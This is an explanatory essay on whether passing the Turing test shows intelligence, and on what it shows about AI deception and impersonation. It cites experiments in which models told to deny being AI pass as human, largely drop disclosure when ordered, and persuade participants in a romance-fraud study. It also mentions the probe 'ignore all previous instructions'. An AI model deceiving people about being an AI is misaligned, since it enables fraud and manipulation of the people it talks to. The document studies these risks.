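In the last three rows, judges told GPT-4o from people more easily than judges in 2024 told ELIZA from people in text (d′ = 1.21). But GPT-4o had a carefully developed persona prompt only in the first row, so the setting can't explain the whole difference between that row and the others. In the last row's experiment, where models imitated someone the judge knew, the small Llama model that Shi and colleagues trained on people's own messages was harder to detect than GPT-4o, with a d′ of 0.68.

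## Does passing show that a model is intelligent?

Turing introduced the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", so he meant a win to tell us something about the machine's mind. He never set out his reasoning as a numbered argument, but Turing's 1950 paper contains the parts of one:

1. We can't observe other people's minds, so we credit people with thought because of how they behave.
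2. A conversation can test almost any human ability.
3. If judges can't tell a machine from a person in conversation, the machine has given as much evidence of thought as the person has.
4. We should therefore credit the machine with thought too.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), notes that "intelligent" in this debate means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. Some critics deny that behaviour alone could ever show this. Others accept behaviour as evidence but doubt that the game provides the right kind.

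### Judging minds by behaviour

Turing defended the first premise against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, you can know that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that a man thinks only by being that man. People usually avoid this conclusion by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most of those who agreed with Jefferson to give up their objection once they saw that it also applied to people.

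We judge other people to be intelligent partly from their behaviour, but also because we know that they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. We lack this additional evidence when the witness is a machine. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* (2025), Jones mentions similar conditions that a critic might add, such as that the machine must produce its behaviour in the right way or have the right history of interaction with the world.

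It is hard to say what the right way to produce intelligent behavior would be. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds turn out to work on different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from that difference alone that they are not intelligent. If he is right, critics who argue from a model's inner workings that it is not intelligent have to say which inner differences matter.

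In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room while people pushed slips of paper with Chinese characters under the door. He knows no Chinese, but a book of instructions tells him which characters to send back, and his replies convince the people outside that he speaks the language. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding, since he would be following one without understanding any Chinese. In a summary of his own paper *Minds, Machines and Searle*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad writes that Searle was attacking the beliefs that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant and that the Turing test is decisive.

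A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers the reply.

No win rate in an imitation game could count for or against Searle's Chinese room argument, because he assumes that the room's replies are already perfect. If the argument works, it works equally well against benchmarks and every other evaluation that looks only at what a model writes. It is therefore a reason not to infer understanding from a pass, but it doesn't help us decide whether a model that wins 73% of its games is more capable than one that wins 21%.

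### A machine with stored answers

Block describes a machine that converses sensibly without thinking. A very large team of programmers goes through every conversation that somebody could type in an hour and records those in which one party's contributions make sense. They might keep that party's contributions consistent by writing what one imagined person, Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a message, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next message, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues in this way.

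This machine would have a sensible reply to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers thought of every reply beforehand, so all the intelligence is theirs. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't infer anything about that person's intelligence from the moves, even if they are brilliant.

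Nobody could build Block's machine in practice. He considers a rough estimate that an hour-long test would require 10<sup>1500</sup> recorded conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the idea that being intelligent simply means being able to converse sensibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly presents the example as an objection to the view that behaviour is logically sufficient for having a mind. A pass could still be good evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it.

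Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block even about the imaginary case. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, Block's example gives no reason to look inside the machine.

A rough calculation suggests that a language model could not be a machine of this kind. A typical judge in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games sent each witness about four messages. Suppose the judge had only a million messages to choose from each time. There would then be (10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> different series of four messages, each needing its own stored reply. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or about one for every 2.5 trillion series. It can't store a reply for each, so it must work out many of its replies from more general patterns.

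Real judges are more predictable than this calculation assumes, because most of them make small talk. Block notes that matching ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, is easier than conversing perfectly. He suggests that a program combining a fairly small stock of stored conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks might be enough to match them. This becomes more feasible as the game gets shorter and more routine, since we can infer very little from a reply to "how's your day going" about how the witness produced it.

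Another possible objection is that a language model only echoes the intelligence of the people who wrote its training text. Block considers a similar objection, that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. A language model does learn, and most of its replies aren't copies. But if it makes a clever joke, the judge can't tell whether it worked the joke out or repeated one from its training text. Finding out would require searching that text or studying the model's inner workings.

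### Are the judges too gullible?

The third premise relies on the judges, and people readily see human qualities in simple programs. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block thinks it would be silly to let the gullibility of the interrogators decide whether a machine thinks. Jones and Bergen trace this objection to Hayes and Ford and to the philosopher Keith Gunderson.

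Gunderson mocked the Turing test in 1964 with a game in which the judge puts a foot through a hole in the wall and guesses whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box that drops rocks on the foot could take the man's place and do just as well without sharing any of the abilities that interest us.

The ELIZA results partly answer the objection that judges are gullible. If judges accepted anything that produced sentences, ELIZA should have won about half of its games, but it won only 23%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with the persona prompt did significantly better than ELIZA in both groups, so gullibility alone can't explain their success.

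ELIZA's rate is only a lower limit on how easily judges are fooled, though. ELIZA is a crude program from the 1960s, and a more fluent program that thinks no more than ELIZA does might fool many more judges. The comparison rules out the explanation that GPT-4.5 won only because judges accept even crude programs, but it leaves open others, such as that GPT-4.5 won by being fluent without thinking.

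GPT-4o's results suggest that win rates don't measure intelligence, even roughly. Without a persona, GPT-4o won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA, even though it can write computer programs and explain a legal contract and ELIZA can't add two numbers.

Jones and Bergen say gullibility alone doesn't explain ELIZA's wins, since many judges chose it because they thought it was too rude to be an AI. This makes the judges look more thoughtful, but it doesn't support the claim that passing shows intelligence. They were choosing the witness that seemed less like a chatbot, and a witness can seem unlike a chatbot without being intelligent.

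### Can an intelligent machine fail?

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. He wrote that if a man tried to pass for a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. That wouldn't show that the man can't think, and a machine might likewise lose because it thinks very differently from us. Turing called this a very strong objection, but thought it needn't trouble us if somebody could build a machine that played well anyway. On this view, passing counts in a machine's favour even though failing doesn't count against it.

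The cognitive scientist Robert French developed the objection in 1990. He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls, and who count something as flying only if they can't tell its flight from a seagull's, so a helicopter would fail. He thought the Turing test had the same fault, because a judge can ask questions whose answers depend on having lived a human life. For example, the judge might ask how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. People's answers reflect many associations they have picked up without noticing. French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as we do could pass, which would make the game a test of specifically human intelligence.

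Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games with a persona, although it has never lived as a human. This result doesn't directly test French's prediction, because he had in mind a judge who prepared such questions in advance and knew how people tend to answer them. Researchers could run his version by asking a few hundred people to rate 50 invented names, then giving judges the average ratings to compare with each witness's answers. A language model might do well, since people's writing reflects some of their associations with words.

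French's complaint about fairness fits the results better. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona prompt and won most of them with it, though the prompt gave the model no new ability to reason. Jones told Popular Science that passing is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for intelligence", because an intelligent system might fail by using the wrong slang.

### Have people changed their minds about intelligence?

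In *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers another reason to distrust the test. People used to think that playing chess at the highest level required general intelligence. Then computers beat the best players by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and most people decided that chess didn't require it. Mitchell suggests that fluent conversation isn't conclusive proof of general intelligence either.

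Rusty Foster, a newsletter writer quoted in Popular Science, says conversation seemed a safer sign of intelligence than chess because, until recently, only thinking beings could produce coherent language, so nobody had to distinguish the language from the thought behind it.

Jones and Bergen find a similar change in how people play the game. In 1950, intelligence may have seemed the main obstacle to appearing human, which would explain why Turing's examples were chess, arithmetic and poetry. Computers now excel at calculation and chess, so people may see social intelligence as the hardest human quality to imitate.

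It was reasonable to stop treating skill at chess as a sign of intelligence after a program won, because that program could do nothing else. The change of mind can still seem unfair, as if people decide that an ability never required intelligence as soon as a machine acquires it. GPT-4.5 differs from the chess program because it can also write programs and solve maths problems. We know this from other tests, since judges in the imitation games rarely asked it to do such things.

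Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He was describing a change in how people would use the word, not a way to prove that machines think.

### What the judges tested

The second premise is about what a conversation can test. Turing wrote that questions and answers seemed suitable for introducing almost any field of human endeavour, and compared the game to an oral examination. In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The author says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the author replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not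 a special one. Questions like these show whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

The examiner asks four questions about a single line of poetry, which is about as many messages as a typical judge sent each witness in one of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in 12% of games, or about 120 of the 1,023. If those were spread evenly, GPT-4.5 with a persona faced such questions in only about 30 of its 254 games. A win rate based on 30 games has a margin of error of about 16 points, and some of the questions concerned current events, which the prompt covered. The overall win rate of 73% is therefore very weak evidence of how GPT-4.5 does when a judge tests its reasoning. Judges in these games didn't test the range of abilities that Turing had in mind, though the second premise may be true of conversation in general.

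Jones and Bergen found that student judges and Prolific judges differed most in accuracy when they asked about logic and maths or current events. Perhaps such questions help only judges who can interpret the answers, though the two groups also had different human witnesses, which might explain the difference.

Even with more time and better questions, a judge can't make a witness answer. Turing's own witness declines to write a sonnet. If nine in ten people would refuse to write a sonnet for a stranger in the middle of a chat, a machine that refuses looks like most people, whether or not it can write one. The persona prompt made refusals easier by giving GPT-4.5 a character with limited knowledge. The game can reveal an ability only if people usually have it and are willing to show it, so even a determined judge would learn more about a witness's everyday competence than about its skill at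 chess or poetry.

The abilities that judges did test aren't trivial. Jones and Bergen count social, emotional and cultural understanding as aspects of intelligence. To answer well, a model has to follow what the judge means, recognise a joke and stay in character. Jones told Popular Science that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones can often match them in maths, but that very large models tend to have better social skills. The experiment didn't test this impression. If he is right, the game measures something that maths benchmarks don't measure.

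### Can a model win by cheap tricks?

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed reliably only with the persona prompt, so a sceptic might say that they won through superficial tricks such as slang and missing full stops. Jones and Bergen answered this in their 2025 preprint. They argued that because every three-party game compares the model directly with a person, the model has to seem more human than each real person it faces, not just plausible. They concluded that models might fail for superficial reasons but "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone". In the 2026 version, they changed "each real person" to half of the real people, which is more accurate because a model can pass while losing half its games.

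Each judge decides what to compare, and a judge who compares only style will choose the model if its style seems more human. The argument wrongly assumes that the presence of a real person forces the judge to look beyond style.

Suppose a machine always writes casually, and 60% of judges simply choose the more casual witness, or toss a coin if both are casual. The other 40% pay attention to what the witnesses say, and they correctly identify the human 70% of the time. If *f* is the share of human witnesses who write formally, then:

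Win rate = 0.6 × (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ 2) + 0.4 × 0.3

| Human witnesses who write formally | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| A quarter | about 50% |
| Half | 57% |
| All | 72% |

The machine gives the same replies in every row, and judges who consider the content of those replies usually identify it. It still wins 50% of its games once about a quarter of its opponents write formally, and nearly three in four when all of them do. In these conditions, style is enough for the machine to pass, even though it would lose if judged on content.

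The numbers are made up, but some of the conditions resemble the experiments, where judges cited linguistic style more often than any other reason. The bottom row of the table is far from what happened, because the human witnesses weren't all formal writers, and brief, casual replies were a sign of a human in those games.

Jones and Bergen are right that style alone isn't enough to pass. A witness who wrote in lowercase but ignored the judge's questions would probably still lose, and GPT-4.5's win rate was 17 percentage points higher than LLaMa's with the same persona prompt. But this doesn't show that passing also takes intelligence of the kind Turing had in mind, since the other requirement might be little more than staying on topic.

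Researchers could measure how much style contributes by having the software edit both witnesses' messages before the judge sees them, for example by lowercasing everything and removing full stops and apostrophes. If GPT-4.5's win rate stayed near 73%, surface style would explain little of its success, whereas a large drop would support the sceptics.

### Humanlikeness or intelligence?

In their preprint, Jones and Bergen wrote that the Turing test is fundamentally "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness". In the 2026 version, they present this more cautiously, as one interpretation that accommodates the various objections. They add that no single test of intelligence could be decisive, and that imitation games can complement benchmarks because people evaluate the models interactively.

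GPT-4.5's results support the view that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. The model did much better when it played someone who knew little and said little. Hiding what it knows should help a system seem human, because most people don't know very much about most things, but it would be strange for a test of intelligence to reward this.

Temtsin and colleagues still regard a pass as evidence of humanlike intelligence if researchers follow Turing's instructions closely. They object to recent calls to abandon the test because they think no machine has yet passed a properly run version. They also think the test could help decide whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence, a term whose meaning Microsoft and OpenAI have disputed in connection with a $13 billion contract.

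Temtsin and colleagues' laboratory games, which have no time limit, answer some of the objections, but nothing in the procedure makes judges ask about a wide range of abilities. The researchers also weaken their case by citing ELIZA's better performance than state-of-the-art chatbots as evidence that the game can track the progress of language models. A test that ranks ELIZA above those chatbots is measuring something other than intelligence.

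A more modest defence is that a pass can be evidence of intelligence without being decisive. A fever is neither necessary nor sufficient for flu, but doctors still consider it because healthy people rarely have one. Similarly, a pass is evidence of intelligence to the extent that unintelligent programs rarely pass. Five minutes of small talk is a weak test because stored phrases and a suitable style can do much to convince a judge. A pass would be much stronger evidence if judges had questioned the machine for an hour, on many subjects, as closely as Turing's examiner questions the author of the sonnet.

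## What does passing show about deceiving people or standing in for them?

In 185 of the 254 five-minute games that GPT-4.5 played with a persona, the judge mistook it for the human witness. Whether or not this is evidence of intelligence, Jones and Bergen argue that it bears directly on two narrower abilities: deceiving people about what they are talking to, and standing in for a real person without anyone noticing, which they call substitutability.

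### From a win rate to an ability

Every win rate belongs to a combination of model, prompt, judges, human witnesses and time limit. A pass is evidence that one such combination works, while a failure is evidence only that one doesn't. Suppose we define a model's ability to pass as the best win rate that any prompt could get out of it against a given group of judges. Then:

Ability to pass ≥ true win rate with any one prompt

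Apart from sampling error, each experiment gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% with a better prompt, and an even better one might raise it again. Anyone who claims that a model can't pass therefore has to describe a serious but unsuccessful search for a prompt that lets it pass.

Win rates are a poor way to rank models for the same reason. With the no-persona prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges, although both are far more capable on almost any other measure. Small samples partly explain the result for GPT-4.5. When the two groups are pooled, it won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. GPT-4o won 27 of 125, a slightly lower rate than ELIZA's.

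The ranking also changes with the prompt, so a fair comparison would use the best prompt researchers could find for each model.

For someone worried about misuse, a pass is useful as a lower bound on how well a model can imitate a person, because a fraudster needs only one combination of model and prompt that works. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, but people can keep using the copies of LLaMa they have downloaded.

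### Lying on instruction

"The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, adding that they seem to be really good at it. But the lie is narrow, since the model only has to let the judge believe it is a person and invent a life to match. Judges asked outright whether a witness was human in only 19% of games, so the model could usually win without denying that it was an AI. The game doesn't test whether a model can conceal a plan or keep up a story to someone who can check it.

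Jones and Bergen told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and the judge had agreed to play. A pass is therefore evidence that a model can deceive people when asked, but not that it would pretend to be human on its own initiative.

Measuring that tendency takes a different kind of experiment. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instructions about whether to disclose that they were AI. They asked each model questions that people had written, like "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" Across the 17 text models, the share of replies that disclosed the model was AI ranged from 8% to 92%. Even two models from OpenAI differed widely, with GPT-4o at 13% and GPT-5.1 at 86%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did.

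These figures are an imperfect measure of lying because the researchers counted evasive replies as failures to disclose. GPT-4o didn't necessarily claim to be a person in the other 87% of cases. Some roles, including those involving scams and dating, also came close to calling for deception, and models disclosed less often in those.

The researchers then varied the instructions for six of the models that had disclosed most often, three that write and three that speak:

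| What the model received | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 75–91% |
| A role | 52–78% |
| An order never to say it was an AI | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, went from nearly 90% in the first condition to less than 5% in the last. A model can thus be candid by default and still deny being an AI when told to, which is all an imitation game requires. Testing a model's tendency to deceive people about being an AI shows how an honest company's chatbot is likely to behave, but we need to test its ability to deceive them to know what a dishonest user could do with it.

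### What a warning is worth

Judges in the three-party game know that one of their two partners is a machine. People outside the laboratory usually have no such warning, so they have less reason to look for signs that they are talking to a machine.

The d′ formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the 2024 two-party study, judges called 33% of the real people machines, a level of suspicion that would make ordinary life online very awkward. Suppose that people without a warning are just as perceptive but need stronger evidence before they suspect anyone. Keeping each machine's d′ from that study fixed gives these results:

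| Real people suspected | GPT-4 suspected | ELIZA suspected |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (as measured) | 46% | 78% |
| 10% | 17% | 47% |
| 2% | 4% | 20% |

In the bottom row, GPT-4 would escape suspicion in about 24 out of 25 conversations, and even ELIZA would in four out of five. The calculation doesn't include two other effects. People who aren't looking for a machine ask fewer revealing questions, which would help the machine further, but a relationship lasting weeks gives it more chances to give itself away.

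Two other differences suggest that the games understate the risk. The judge can compare the machine with an honest person answering at the same time, but someone contacted by a stranger on a dating site has nobody to compare the stranger with. The honest person also has an advantage over the machine because they don't need to invent anything. In a fraud, the alternative to the machine is a human con artist, who also has to keep up a false story.

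Other differences make deception harder outside the test. A judge who can't tell which is the machine must still choose, and half of those guesses count as wins for the machine. Someone equally unsure about a stranger who wants money can stop replying, look up the stranger's employer, ask for a video call or talk to a friend. They also have more reason to check than a student earning course credit.

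These effects can't be added up. The share of people who would fall for a machine could be higher or lower than its 73% win rate, depending on what the machine asks them to do.

### People who had no warning

*RealityTest* asked 503 UK adults whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI. Almost 63% had, mostly with customer service. This figure doesn't measure how often people fail to notice a machine, because those who were fully deceived had no doubts to report, and some of the reported doubts were presumably about humans.

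The researchers also gave 784 people from 49 countries situations of this kind and asked what they would say next to find out whether their partner was an AI. In 31% of the responses, people asked directly. About 3% used a trick such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions, although verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games were unusually accurate when interrogators tried such tricks. Another 37% didn't probe at all, partly because some participants had misunderstood the task. People were less likely to ask directly in the dating scenarios, perhaps because the question would offend a real match. Fewer people would probably ask if no researcher had told them to find out.

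Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger builds an emotional bond before suggesting an investment. They told participants that they would chat with two people for a week. One partner was a person, and the other was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each partner on WhatsApp, and the conversations were strictly platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

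The 22 people who finished trusted the machine more than the person (P = 0.007). They also sent it most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". Some briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Forty-six per cent installed the app the machine recommended, while 18% installed the one the person recommended.

The trust result is fairly convincing for such a small study, but the evidence on the apps is weaker. The percentages correspond to 10 people who installed the machine's app and 4 who installed the person's. Chance would produce a difference like this about 3% of the time if all 4 also installed the machine's app, and about 18% of the time if none did. The machine also recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle game, so some participants may just have preferred the productivity app.

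The human partners were university employees with six hours' training who chatted as part of their regular work. A practised fraudster might have done better. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and although they gave unrelated reasons, those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more than those who left. Participants also had even less reason for suspicion than someone who receives an unexpected message, because the researchers had told them that both partners were human.

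Even so, this is the best evidence here that a model can go undetected for much longer than fifteen minutes when nobody is looking for an AI. The Personal Imitation Game, which also gave no warning, supports this, since most of the friends never suspected an AI.

### Customer service, companionship and fraud

Like the game, a customer service chat is a short, typed conversation between strangers. Jones and Bergen conclude that models could take over parts of jobs that consist of brief exchanges without anyone noticing. This is plausible for the conversation itself, but the customer also wants a refund or a working account, and the game doesn't test whether a witness can provide either. The taciturn teenage persona that won the game would be a poor customer service agent. A company also doesn't need a model that can pass, because customers may be happy to get help from a machine that says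 it is one.

Companionship has less to do with the imitation game, because people who use companion apps generally know that they are talking to a machine. Without deceiving them, the app can take up time that they might have spent with friends. Jones and Bergen worry about this displacement, but a model that loses every imitation game could also cause it. Five minutes of small talk tests very little of what a model would have to do to pose as a real friend or partner. Over months, the other person will remember what it said earlier, want to meet, and need help that a text message can't provide.

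Fraud is the closest match to an imitation game, because it depends on the victim's mistake. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the early stages, finding victims and winning their trust by text. All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies.

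However, the operations had not replaced their workers. The insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Senior staff also kept the final stage, in which victims hand over their money, for themselves. A cheaper model might therefore lead to more automation, but a higher win rate alone wouldn't change much, since the ability to seem human for a while was evidently not the obstacle.

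These gangs also drop people who keep expressing doubts, so a machine could succeed at this work even if most people realized it wasn't human. And many victims were talking to a person who pasted in a model's replies, unlike either witness in an imitation game. That person can make a real video call or answer a question that would have exposed the model.

### "Counterfeit people"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that the law should forbid making or passing along "counterfeit people", his name for AI systems that pass for human. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and compared making them to counterfeiting money, which societies punish severely because it undermines the trust they depend on. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces the main passages.

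Dennett argued, roughly, that we naturally trust whatever behaves like a person, so whoever controls convincing fakes can use that trust to manipulate us. Once fakes are common, he thought, we will have to check everyone we meet, and even reliable ways of exposing fakes won't prevent the damage to trust. He expected some people to be talked into policies that leave them easier to manipulate, and others to stop paying attention. In his view, democracy can't survive either outcome because it needs the informed consent of the governed. He therefore wanted harsh penalties, legal liability for developers, and watermarks that phones and computers would detect.

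The imitation games support the early steps of the argument, since models can pass for people in short chats and wary judges do mistake real people for machines. The later steps are predictions about whole societies, which no chat experiment could confirm. The games also give some reason to doubt the remedy, at least for text, because a four-word reply has hardly any room for a hidden pattern.

Replying to Dennett, the philosopher John Danaher suggests on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that we may find technical ways to tell people from fakes. The technology behind the fakes can also help people, for example as a tutor, so he thinks Dennett has to show that the harmful uses will outweigh the good ones. Danaher agrees that AI could be used to manipulate people but doubts that the danger comes mainly from its resemblance to a person, since a system that everyone knows to be a machine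 might manipulate them just as well.

This last objection matters most, because if Danaher is right, making chatbots identify themselves would prevent little of the harm. Gressel and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether he is. Their participants believed both partners were human, so the disguise can't explain why they preferred the machine. A better test would have two groups chat with the same model for a week, with only one group told that it is a machine. If the share of people who installed the app were nearly as high in the informed group as in the other, the disguise would matter less than Dennett thought.

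Some critics accused Dennett of contradicting himself. He had long held that a system has beliefs if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as having them, which seems to rule out fakes. Danaher defends him by pointing out that having beliefs isn't enough to make something a person. Dennett's concern about powerful groups commanding armies of persuasive agents would also apply if the agents were real people.

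Dennett's ban has not become law, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus still calls for a US federal version in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*. The European Union requires disclosure instead. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious from the context (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Mondaq (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Judges who knew that one witness was a machine still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in most of their games, so a provider would be unwise to assume that the conversation alone makes it obvious that a chatbot is an AI.
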